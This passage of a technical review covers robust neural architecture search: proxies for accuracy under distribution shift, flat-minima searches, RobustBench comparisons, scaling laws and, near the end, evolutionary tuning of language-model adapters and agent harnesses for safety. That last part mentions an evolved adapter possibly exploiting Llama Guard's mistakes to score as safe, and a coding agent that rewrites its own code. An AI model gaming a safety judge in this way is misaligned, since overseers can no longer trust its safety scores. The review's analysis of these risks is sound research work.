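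| MeCo | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Jacobian | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

Parameter count predicts accuracy under shift better than any of the proxies, but none of the scores is reliable. Parameter count's Kendall coefficient of 0.36 means that, if there are no ties, the larger of two networks is more accurate in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for DSS is 67%. The correlations also vary considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for parameter count.

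All nine scores fail on ImageNet-D. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's images, which are the hardest of a generated set and sometimes are distorted or show objects in implausible places. ImageNet-A also contains only images that classifiers found hard, yet most of the proxies work best there, so difficulty alone cannot explain the failure.

### Is a wider embedding better, or just bigger?

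Of the design choices Ho and colleagues examined, embedding length correlated most strongly with accuracy under shift. In the Small networks, the embedding has 320, 384 or 448 numbers per patch. Accuracy under shift falls into two clusters, and most networks with 320-number embeddings are in the lower one. With the other design choices held nearly constant, the correlation between embedding length and accuracy was 0.65. The number of layers had a correlation of only 0.19 across the benchmark.

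Longer embeddings also add parameters, so the effect could come from model size alone. Extra depth adds parameters too and seems to help much less, but the comparison is uneven because the longest embedding is 40% longer than the shortest, while the deepest Small networks have only about 17% more layers than the shallowest.

Ho and colleagues address this better in a separate experiment. They changed one property at a time in ViT-B-32, a hand-designed vision transformer, then trained each version on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on ImageNet-R.

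| Change | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 million | 41.58% |
| Embedding from 768 to 840 | 98.6 million | 48.28% |
| Wider layers between the attention steps | 101.7 million | 42.61% |
| 16 layers instead of 12 | 115.9 million | 37.80% |
| 128 attention heads instead of 12 | 87.5 million | 43.47% |

The longer embedding gained 6.7 points. Of two other changes that added even more parameters, one gained one point and the other lost almost four. ViT-L-32, with 306 million parameters, reached only 44.33%. This suggests that design matters, not just size. But a gain that large from making the embedding 9% longer is surprising, and Ho and colleagues don't report repeated runs or accuracy on ordinary images. The longer embedding may have improved training on a small dataset in general, without specifically helping under distribution shift.

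A second test, on the Swin family of transformers, gives a much smaller advantage. Swin-T with a longer embedding reached 48.28%, compared with 47.77% for Swin-S, a deeper model of almost the same size. The result for the modified ViT-B-32 is also 48.28%, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

Ho and colleagues suggest that longer embeddings help a network learn fine detail. When they left only the fine detail in ImageNet-R images, networks with longer embeddings were more accurate. Bai and colleagues' architectures used many dilated convolutions, whose filters cover a larger area of the image. The researchers think this helps a network learn an object's shape instead of its colour and texture. No one has tested either explanation by changing what a network relies on while keeping its architecture the same.

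### Flat minima as a stand-in

Another group of searches selects architectures without shifted images by looking for flat minima, where the loss stays low when the trained weights change slightly. The reasoning is that a shift in the data moves the loss surface a little, which raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum.

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GeNAS*, add random noise of increasing strength $\sigma_1 < \dots < \sigma_t$ to the weights that a candidate inherits from a supernet. With $L_i$ for the validation loss at strength $\sigma_i$, their score is

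$$F = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left|\frac{L_{i+1} - L_i}{\sigma_{i+1} - \sigma_i}\right| + \lambda \left|\frac{L_1}{\sigma_1}\right|\right)^{-1}.$$

The sum measures how steeply the loss rises, and the last term measures its starting value. The last term is necessary because the least accurate NAS-Bench-201 networks had the flattest losses. Like a constant classifier, a network that has learned little performs only slightly worse when its weights change.

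In practice, the last term largely determines the score. Jeong and colleagues got the best results on CIFAR-10 with noise strengths of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02. If the loss at these strengths is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the slopes contribute 12.5 + 20 = 32.5 and the last term contributes 500. On NAS-Bench-201, the score's Kendall correlation with ordinary accuracy was only 0.18 with $\lambda = 0$. The correlation was 0.60 with $\lambda = 1$ and still 0.58 with $\lambda = 16$, where flatness hardly affects the score.

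The results under shift are also modest. Jeong and colleagues searched on CIFAR-100 and trained the selected networks on ImageNet. The network that GeNAS found by searching for flatness had 76.05% ordinary accuracy, compared with 75.37% for the one from an otherwise similar search for accuracy. Its lead was slightly smaller on ImageNetV2 (63.38% to 62.84%) and larger on ImageNet-A (5.65% to 3.91%), though both accuracies there were very low. A second GeNAS search, which combined flatness with another score, produced a network with only 4.37% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

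Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2024), in *FlatNAS*, measure flatness as the average increase in training error when every weight changes by random noise in proportion to its size:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_z\big[E_{\text{train}}(w + \sigma z \odot w)\big] - E_{\text{train}}(w), \qquad \sigma = 0.05.$$

An evolutionary search then minimises both the number of parameters and a weighted sum of classification error and $R$. It trains its candidates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. SAM itself favours flat minima, so Gambella and colleagues also used it to train a network from CNAS, the same search without the flatness objective. The last two columns give the average error on corrupted images.

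| Search | Final training | $R$ on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Ordinary | 17.51 | 34.58% | 53.93% |
| CNAS | SAM | 2.18 | 31.48% | 50.76% |
| FlatNAS, 10% weight on flatness | SAM | 6.18 | 30.19% | 51.66% |
| FlatNAS, 50% weight on flatness | SAM | 2.11 | 26.58% | 48.71% |
| FlatNAS, 90% weight on flatness | SAM | 7.85 | 35.26% | 56.35% |

Switching CNAS to SAM lowered the error by about three points on both datasets. The best FlatNAS search lowered it by another 4.9 and 2.1 points. But that search used the best of three settings, as measured on the corrupted images themselves, and the other two did not consistently beat CNAS with SAM.

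It is also doubtful that flatness caused the improvement. The best FlatNAS network and the CNAS network with SAM are almost equally flat on CIFAR-10 (2.11 and 2.18), but their errors on corrupted images differ by nearly five points. The search that gave flatness the most weight found the least flat of the four networks trained with SAM.

Image resolution could be part of the explanation. The search can choose any resolution from 128 to 224 pixels in steps of four, and Gambella and colleagues created the corrupted images separately for each resolution. The same blur or noise may do more harm at one resolution than at another, so the tests may not have been equally difficult for all the networks.

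*Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) applies the idea to the architecture instead of the weights. It found that accurate architectures in the NAS-Bench-201 and DARTS spaces cluster together, and its method steers a gradient-based search towards them. This can help a search find accurate networks, but an architecture with accurate neighbours does not necessarily handle shifted inputs well.

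### Searching for OOD detection

A search for OOD detection also needs a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, because no one can collect every kind in advance. NADS learns a probability distribution over architectures instead of choosing one, and estimates uncertainty from several architectures together. *NADS* (2020) compares this with an ensemble made by training one fixed architecture several times from different random starting weights. The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

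| Unfamiliar images | Fixed architecture | NADS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.44% | 91.23% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.48% | 97.65% |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 91.55% | 99.83% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

CIFAR-100 is the hardest of these tests because its images look much like those in CIFAR-10, and NADS gains most on it. With a threshold that handles 95% of one kind of input correctly, the error rate on the other kind fell from 65% to 36%. These results are better evidence for a search than most of those on OOD generalisation, but they don't show whether the gain comes from better architectures found by the search or from combining any mix of different architectures. A comparison with an ensemble of randomly drawn architectures would distinguish the two.

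The more recent *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) searches for a detection method rather than changing the model. Language models propose and improve formulas that estimate whether a claim written by a language model is false. The search scored candidates on a single dataset, but the winning formulas also worked on others. Across nine datasets, they achieved a relative improvement in AUROC of up to 6.7% over strong existing methods.

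### Does selecting on one shift help with another?

The formulas from that search did not transfer well to a second task, selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. A new search on that task restored competitive results. The formulas therefore generalize across datasets but are partly specific to the task used in the search.

Bai and colleagues tested whether architectures transfer between image shifts by fine-tuning those found on PACS and NICO on fingerprints. Those from PACS reached 97.7% to 98.4% on unseen sensors, close to the 98.8% of the architecture found on fingerprints. Those from NICO reached only 94.4% and 90.7%, and the second is below plain ResNet-18. Bai and colleagues suggest that the better NICO architecture benefited from having more parameters, but size is not a convincing explanation because the architectures found on fingerprints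 are smaller than both NICO architectures and did better.

PACS may simply resemble the fingerprint task more closely than NICO does. In both PACS and the fingerprint task, the style of the whole image changes, while in NICO mainly the object's surroundings change. It is also possible that many architectures in this search space would do well on fingerprints. Bai and colleagues did not include an architecture from an ordinary search, which would have shown whether selecting for a shift helped.

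Among the vision transformers, larger networks tend to do better on ImageNet-A and slightly worse on ImageNet-D, so a search that selects on one of these sets could easily choose a poor network for the other. In Jung and colleagues' data, network rankings were mostly unrelated even between different image corruptions. Selecting on several shifts and testing on a type the search never used would be safer than relying on a single shift.

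### Do adversarial and OOD robustness improve together?

An attack searches for the most harmful change within a very small size limit, while a natural shift may change an image a great deal but isn't chosen to cause errors. There is little evidence that one architecture would handle both well, though it is possible. Li's thesis treats them as separate problems and uses one search for adversarial robustness and another, AdaptNAS, for OOD robustness.

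The two adversarial proxies in Ho and colleagues' comparison did not predict accuracy under shift very well. CRoZe had a correlation of 0.30 and the Jacobian 0.08, both lower than the correlation for parameter count. This is only indirect evidence about how adversarial robustness relates to accuracy under shift, because neither proxy measures adversarial robustness very accurately and they did not attack the networks.

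If longer embeddings do help under distribution shift because they capture fine detail, robustness to shift might conflict with robustness to adversarial attacks. Small perturbations can alter fine detail without visibly changing an object's shape, so a network that relies on that detail could handle sketches better but be more vulnerable to attacks.

Jung and colleagues' dataset would allow a more direct test of whether the same architectures do best under attack and on corrupted images, since it covers both. The comparison would have to use a small attack budget such as 1/255, where the networks still differ measurably, and it would cover only networks with standard training. Answering the same question for adversarially trained networks would require testing the NAS-RobBench-201 networks on corrupted images as well.

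## How do searched models compare with hand-designed ones and with more training data?

Studies of robust search mostly compare their networks with other searched networks, or with general-purpose ones such as ResNet-18. Someone who needs a robust model could instead choose a network that people designed for adversarial training, or train an ordinary network on much more data. In the best-controlled comparison so far, the best searched network was 1.2 percentage points more robust than a standard hand-designed one with the same amount of computation per image. A network designed by hand for robustness was 2.8 points better. Improved training methods and extra data have gained between 13 and 20 points.

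### The public rankings

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, or under a more effective attack if someone has found one. It has 99 entries, the newest from 2024, and the table shows a selection of them.

| Rank | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
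| 4 | Ra-WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 39 | WRN-34-10 | None | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| 79 | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 99 | WRN-28-10, standard training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |

WRN stands for wide residual network, a hand-designed family from 2016. In WRN-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the multiplier on the number of channels. The two WRN-34-10 entries have the same architecture and use no extra data, so the 14-point difference between them comes from better training methods.

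Judging by titles and architecture names, none of the 99 entries came from an architecture search. The closest are two compressed models, whose designers removed weights from a hand-designed network. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking has no searched networks either, and a WRN-70-16 leads it with 42.66%. In a copy of RobustBench's ImageNet table on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, large vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a hand-designed convolutional network, fill the top places. The leader has 59.68% accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

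The absence of searched networks from the rankings is only weak evidence against them. Researchers choose whether to submit their models, and the rankings favour large networks trained on a lot of data. The ARNAS network, with 52.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, would rank 70th on CIFAR-10, just ahead of a ResNet-18 also trained without extra data.

### Design rules made by hand

A residual network is divided into stages, each a series of similar blocks that work at one image resolution. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that making the last stage smaller improves robustness, and proposed a network called WRN-34-R. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) retested WRN-34-R and measured 53.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.3 points more than an ordinary network with about as many parameters.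 But WRN-34-R needs twice as much computation per image, and it beat an ordinary network with equal computation by only 0.6 points.

Huang, Lu and colleagues then looked for rules that set depth and width together. They adversarially trained all 343 combinations of seven depths across three stages, and all 512 combinations of eight widths. The distribution of blocks and channels across the stages mattered, but adding more of them did not reliably help. In the best networks, the last stage was narrow and had about half as many blocks as each of the others. In further tests, deep, narrow networks with a depth-to-width ratio of about 7 to 3 did best. Their smallest network, RobustResNet-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages and width multipliers of 5, 7 and 3. WRN-28-10, which needs about as much computation, has four blocks and a width multiplier of 10 in every stage.

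They also redesigned the block, which raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.78% to 60.48% in a network of about 265 million parameters. More than half of the gain came from splitting each convolution into a hierarchy of smaller ones.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, reached a similar rule on ImageNet. They divide the number of channels by the number of blocks in every stage except the last, and recommend keeping the average of these ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The average is 32 for the original ResNet-50 and 9 for their version, which has 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels in its first three stages. Their other rules concern the first layers, the activation function, and a module that rescales channels. Applying all the rules raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 34.96% to 44.14% at almost the same size. WRN-101-2,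 which has five times as many parameters as the improved ResNet-50, reached 42.00%. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, between 0.3 and 3.5 points.

The two studies disagree on some details. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the channel-rescaling module harms robustness unless a skip connection bypasses it, while Peng and colleagues found that it helps if it compresses the channels less. But both studies favour deep, narrow networks with a small last stage, and in the ARNAS experiments, a narrow last third also gave the largest gain.

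Calling these networks hand-designed is somewhat misleading, because their designs came from simple searches in small spaces. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained 855 networks to obtain their rules for depth and width, and Peng and colleagues sampled configurations at random. The researchers then turned the results into a rule that others can apply at new sizes, whereas most architecture searches return a single cell or network.

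### Searched and hand-designed networks with the same training

Huang, Lu and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison with searched networks. They trained every network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, and averaged the results of three runs. All the networks need about 5 billion operations per image. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10, and the attack is AutoAttack at 8/255.

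| Network | Origin | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustResNet-A1 | Hand-designed for robustness | 19.2 million | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| AdvRush | Searched | 32.6 million | 84.95% | 52.90% |
| WRN-28-10 | Hand-designed | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RACL | Searched | 32.5 million | 83.91% | 51.37% |
| RobNet-large | Searched | 33.3 million | 84.57% | 47.48% |

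Guo and colleagues reported that RobNets were more robust than other widely used architectures, but in this comparison RobNet-large is four points behind WRN-28-10. AdvRush beats WRN-28-10, but by less than half of RobustResNet-A1's margin. On CIFAR-100, RobustResNet-A1 again comes first with 26.75%, and AdvRush and WRN-28-10 are level at about 25.3%.

The comparison may be unfair to the searches. AdvRush and RACL found cells for networks of a few million parameters, and Huang, Lu and colleagues enlarged those networks by repeating and widening the cells. A search run at the larger size might have chosen different cells. Averaging three training runs reduces noise, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, but each search contributed only one architecture, so the results don't show how well each search would do on average.

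*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* argues that fixed rules like those behind RobustResNets are too rigid, because the best distribution of depth and width depends on the attack and the available computation. Its search uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to shrink a large network for each combination of the two. Under AutoAttack, the agent removed most from the last stage and least from the first two, which is consistent with the hand-made rules. The score that guides the agent is noisy because each candidate's accuracy is measured on only 256 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points, which is larger than the gap between RobustResNet-A1 and WRN-28-10.

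### What extra data and compute buy

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but a generative model trained on them can produce millions of similar ones. Peng and colleagues trained ordinary networks and redesigned versions of the same size, both with and without generated images. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | No synthetic images | 1 million | 50 million |
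|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 37 million | 48.45% | 61.66% | – |
| Redesigned | 37 million | 51.96% | 65.11% | – |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50.19% | 65.02% | 70.69% |
| Redesigned | 267 million | 52.13% | 66.33% | 71.07% |

Training with one million synthetic images raises accuracy by 13 to 15 points, though part of this gain comes from a change in training method. Going from one million to 50 million images adds another five to six points. The redesign gains much less, and its advantage on the larger network falls from 1.9 points without synthetic images to 0.4 with 50 million. On the smaller network, though, the redesigned WRN-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images matches the ordinary WRN-70-16, which is seven times as large.

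Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict how far such improvements can go. They adversarially trained eight sizes of WRN on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Training takes about $7822\,ND$ operations, compared with $6\,ND$ for an ordinary language model. For perfectly realistic images, the best $N$ grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best $D$ as compute to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much compute, one should therefore use a network about nine times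 as large and 11 times as many images.

By this standard, the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters beat it, 71.59% to 70.69%, using the same training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained the WRN-94-16 that leads the ranking. Its training processed 500 million images and took over $10^{21}$ operations.

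More compute will not keep helping at this rate. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that larger models bring less than proportionate gains. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better architectures and training algorithms, which supports architecture research, including search.

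They also investigated why the limit is below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had misclassified. They could not reliably recognise 727 of them, because the attack had made the object unclear or made it look like another class. The study is small, but it suggests that a model could only get a perfect score on the usual measure by giving some answers that people would consider wrong.

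Scale has also brought large gains on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. (2024) adversarially trained an ordinary vision transformer on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion captioned images. The model beat the previous record for accuracy under L-infinity attacks by 11.4 points.

### What a fair comparison needs

Size is the most common confounder. One study in the CIFAR-10 ranking trained several networks with the same method and 100 million synthetic images. Its ResNet-18, with about 11.2 million parameters, reached 58.50%, and its WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million, reached 63.38%. A search that compared networks of these two sizes could report a gain of almost five points without having found a better design. Larger networks do not always do better, as NERO-Net's result against its much smaller starting architecture shows, but comparisons still need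 to control for size. They need to match both parameter count and computation, or at least report both, because networks such as WRN-34-R look better on one measure than on the other.

The networks also need the same training, preferably with more than one method, because a design's measured gain can vary widely between methods. For WRN-28-10, Peng and colleagues' redesign gained 3.5 points with the original form of adversarial training, but only 0.3 with TRADES and 0.5 with a third method, MART. Researchers should also tune the learning rate and other settings separately for each network, with equal effort.

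Robustness comparisons should use at least AutoAttack, because weaker attacks can overstate a design's advantage. For the WRN-70-16 pair trained on 50 million synthetic images, the redesign's advantage was 1.39 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.38 under AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in unusual networks, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks adapted to a specific model. One network with an added component that behaves like a differential equation had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when testers added examples made against the network it was built from. Another, which passes on only the strongest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers restarted two of the attacks more often. Model-specific attacks are therefore most important for searches that can produce unusual structures.

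Repeating the whole search matters as much as retraining its winner, because a search that finds one good network may have been lucky. The comparison should also account for the search's compute. If a search takes four GPU days, the alternative should get four more GPU days of training or tuning. Counting compute would not always favour hand design, since the RobustResNet rules drew on 855 networks. But people can reuse a rule without repeating that work, while many searches have to be rerun for a new dataset or size.

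The comparison of AdvRush, RACL and RobNet with RobustResNet-A1 meets most of these conditions. It matches the models' computation and training, uses AutoAttack and averages several runs, but it doesn't count the resources used for search or repeat the searches.

### When the model has to be small

The scaling formula also suggests that search could be most useful for devices that limit $N$, such as phones and sensors. At a given $N$, no amount of data can bring the loss below $A/N^\alpha + E$. A better architecture could lower $A$ or raise $\alpha$, but Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula only to WRNs and did not test this.

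Hand-made rules are less of an alternative to search for small networks. RobustResNets start at 19 million parameters and Peng and colleagues' networks at 26 million, while many searched networks have fewer than six million. TRNAS networks average 52.96% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 3.4 million parameters. In Peng and colleagues' tests, WRN-28-10 reached 53.13% with the original form of adversarial training and ten times as many parameters. This comparison is only rough because the training differed. It also provides little evidence about robustness as an objective, since PDARTS did almost as well at a similar size.

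Longer training is another way to make up for a moderate reduction in network size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can match the original if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images, which raises total compute by only 10%. The extra compute grows quickly for much smaller networks, and below a certain size no amount of data is enough.

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) addresses a different problem. Each type of device may need its own network, and training each network separately takes more computation with each added device. ProARD trains one supernet with about $2 \times 10^{19}$ possible subnetworks of varying depth and width, then picks one for each device without retraining.

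The largest network in the supernet first goes through adversarial training and then acts as a teacher. The smaller networks, called students, learn to reproduce its outputs on both clean and attacked images, a method known as distillation. With $S$ for the student's output, $T$ for the teacher's and KL for a measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities, the student minimises

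$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(S(x+\delta), T(x)\big).$$

When random students are trained from the start, even the most accurate one is about 13 points below a separately trained ResNet-50 in both clean and robust accuracy. ProARD therefore varies only the width at first, then also the depth, and finally the number of channels inside each block. This raised clean accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% compared with random sampling, which roughly closes the gap with ResNet-50. Mousavi and colleagues also report a 60-fold reduction in computation.

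An evolutionary search chooses a student by balancing clean accuracy, robust accuracy and computation. It estimates both accuracies with a predictor trained on 2,000 measured students, which is typically off by about 0.7 points on each. That is precise enough to reject bad students but not to rank the best ones. The robustness figures come from PGD, so they may be too high. Still, this method can adapt one training run to many devices, which neither a fixed design rule nor more data can do.

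### Evidence closer to practical use

Robustness on small images doesn't guarantee robustness on larger ones. Feng and colleagues' network did best in their comparison of searched networks on ImageNet, with 10.38% accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models in the RobustBench copy range from 25% to 60%, but they differ in training, size and possibly attack budget, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the architecture. The budget alone can have a large effect. The accuracy of Peng and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD fell from 38.96% at 4/255 to 15.83% at 8/255.

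Hand-designed networks have better evidence at this scale. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first layer of transformers and ConvNeXts, which cuts the image into separate patches, with overlapping convolutions. Together with changes in training, this took small models to 50.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 and large ones to 56.3%, gains of 5.8 and 2.8 points over earlier work. The changes helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which the models had not met in training. (An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes to an image.)

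For natural corruptions, simple changes to the training images can work better than an elaborate search. FlatNAS's best network had an error of 26.58% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary WRN-28-10 with standard training has almost the same error, 26.54%, in the corruption ranking on Ecosyste.ms. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, reached 11.18% with the much narrower WRN-40-2. The FlatNAS test used images of a different resolution, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but resolution seems unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

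Real devices add problems that none of these rankings measure. Gambella and colleagues say a robust model should withstand hardware noise, among other disturbances, and point out that making a network efficient doesn't make it robust. ProARD is motivated by the needs of phones and other small devices, but its tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. NAS-OoD's fingerprint experiment is closer to an application, but it tested how the network handles an unfamiliar sensor, not an attacker. A convincing field test would have to run a searched network and a conventionally designed one of equal size on the same device, and record their errors as conditions change and people try to fool them.

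## Does the approach extend to training settings and language-model agents?

Besides choosing architectures, researchers now use the same kind of search to tune training settings, adjust the weights of language models and rewrite the software that turns a language model into an agent. The largest reported gains are for agents. One search raised the share of coding tasks that an agent solved both correctly and securely from 37% to 67%, on kinds of bugs that the search had not used. But the test sets for agents are small, and an agent can get a good safety score in ways that an image classifier cannot.

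### Training settings

People usually choose many training settings by hand, such as how strongly to distort the training images. Population-based training (PBT) tunes these settings during training by running many models side by side and regularly overwriting the weakest with copies of the strongest. Each copy keeps the strong model's weights but gets slightly different settings. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MO-PBT, which extends PBT to several objectives.

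In its robustness experiment, MO-PBT trains 32 copies of a small wide residual network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the TRADES loss. It adjusts RandAugment, which applies random edits to the training images, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. After every two passes over the data, it replaces the worst eight models with copies of models chosen at random from the best eight.

MO-PBT sorts the models into fronts as NSGA-II does, but orders each front differently. It starts with the model that is best on the first objective, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already ranked. In the earlier NSGA-II example, it would rank A first for its clean accuracy, then C, B and F.

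PBT returns the same models it scores, so it avoids a common weakness of architecture search, where the best model has to be retrained and may not keep its ranking. But PBT also favours settings that improve a model quickly, since a model that starts slowly may be overwritten before it catches up. DARTS has a similar bias.

MO-PBT achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness than random search, single-objective PBT and MO-ASHA, a method that stops weak training runs early. Dushatskiy and colleagues compared the methods by hypervolume, which summarizes the whole Pareto front but does not show how much robustness a user gains at a given clean accuracy. They also used the attack from the original TRADES study, which predates AutoAttack.

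MO-PBT can also tune part of the loss. In a fairness experiment, it adjusted the weight of a penalty for making different predictions for men and women.

### When only capability counts

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) measured the effect in three small models, using two methods that let a model improve by training on its own output. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first, and about 70% to 75% after 500 training steps that rewarded only capability. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. These methods use gradients, not evolutionary search, but a search that scores only capability protects safety no better.

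Adding safety to the score is one remedy. Liu and colleagues instead identified the internal features that most affect refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. They report that this preserved safety better than a safety reward did.

### Evolving a language model's weights

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, made safety one of three objectives. A full language model has too many weights to evolve directly, so EvoPref evolves small add-ons called LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

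$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 131,072.

EvoPref evolves 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct over 50 generations and selects them with NSGA-II. A reward model scores helpfulness, the Llama Guard classifier scores harmlessness, and 100 TruthfulQA questions measure honesty. An archive divides the range of possible scores into 1,000 cells and keeps at most one adapter per cell.

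EvoPref combines two parent adapters by averaging their $A$ matrices and their $B$ matrices separately. This keeps the child adapter small but can erase a change that both parents share. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with $B = 2$ and $A = 3$ in one parent and $B = -2$ and $A = -3$ in the other. Both parents add 6 to the original weight, but an equal average gives $B = A = 0$, so the child adds nothing. Removing this crossover step still made the results slightly worse.

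On 500 adversarial prompts, the evolved models gave safe responses 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, a gradient-based training method. The adapter chosen for safety reached 93.8%. But Llama Guard scored the responses in both the search and this test, so an adapter could do well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. ORPO also had no access to Llama Guard's scores during training. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that combined the same three objectives into a weighted sum, is a better comparison. It reached 88.8%.

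Guo and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the search had not used. The safest adapter responded safely to 91.2% of them, compared with 86.4% for ORPO. This is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new prompts, but it does not show whether a different judge would find the same improvement.

A model that refuses every request could score perfectly on harmlessness, and a Pareto search might keep it despite its low helpfulness. EvoPref's safest adapter avoided this extreme, scoring 7.53 for conversation quality, almost the same as ORPO's 7.58.

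### From models to agents

An agent harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a language model into an agent. Changing the harness can change how safely the agent behaves even if the model stays the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of language model.

AgentBreeder, by Rosser and Foerster, evolves designs in which several agents work together. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as considering both capability and safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a resulting 79.4% improvement in safety. If this is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 36% or from 50% to 90%, so it is hard to interpret without the starting score.

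Other searches have left safety out. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps changes that raise its scores on capability tests. The paper suggests requiring each new version to pass safety tests before it can make further changes.

### How Harmony Harness searches

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves harnesses for agents that write code. Each task has ordinary tests, which check whether the code works, and an exploit, which checks whether it has a particular security flaw. The agent never sees the exploit while writing the code. The tasks come from SecRepoBench, where the agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects, and BaxBench, where it writes complete web backends.

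The search starts from a simple harness and repeats five steps:

1. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the error messages and failed tests, then proposes a cause. It has to quote evidence from the logs, and a program checks that the quotation is real.
2. **Edit.** The language model changes the harness's tools, its reusable instructions or its control code. It stores each change as either general or specific to the current set of tasks.
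3. **Validate.** Automatic checks confirm that the new harness runs and that the edit has not deleted any of its built-in tests.
4. **Score.** The new harness attempts the search tasks and gets separate scores for functionality and security.
5. **Replace.** The new harness can replace up to two existing ones if it scores better on their criteria.

Each existing harness has its own weights $\lambda_j$ for the two objectives. The search compares harnesses by their largest weighted shortfall from the best values found so far, $z_j$:

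$$g(H) = \max_j \; \lambda_j\,\big(z_j - f_j(H)\big).$$

A lower score is better. In the first example of a Pareto front, no weighted sum could select candidate C, which has 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy. The best values in that example were 94% clean and 50% robust. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, C's weighted shortfalls from those values are 2.8 and 2.4, and its score is the larger of the two, 2.8. B and D both score 3.6, so C has the best score.

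When the finished agent gets a task, a planner chooses which parts of the harness to use. Unlike a fixed neural network, the agent can therefore follow a different procedure for each input.

### Does improving one objective harm the other?

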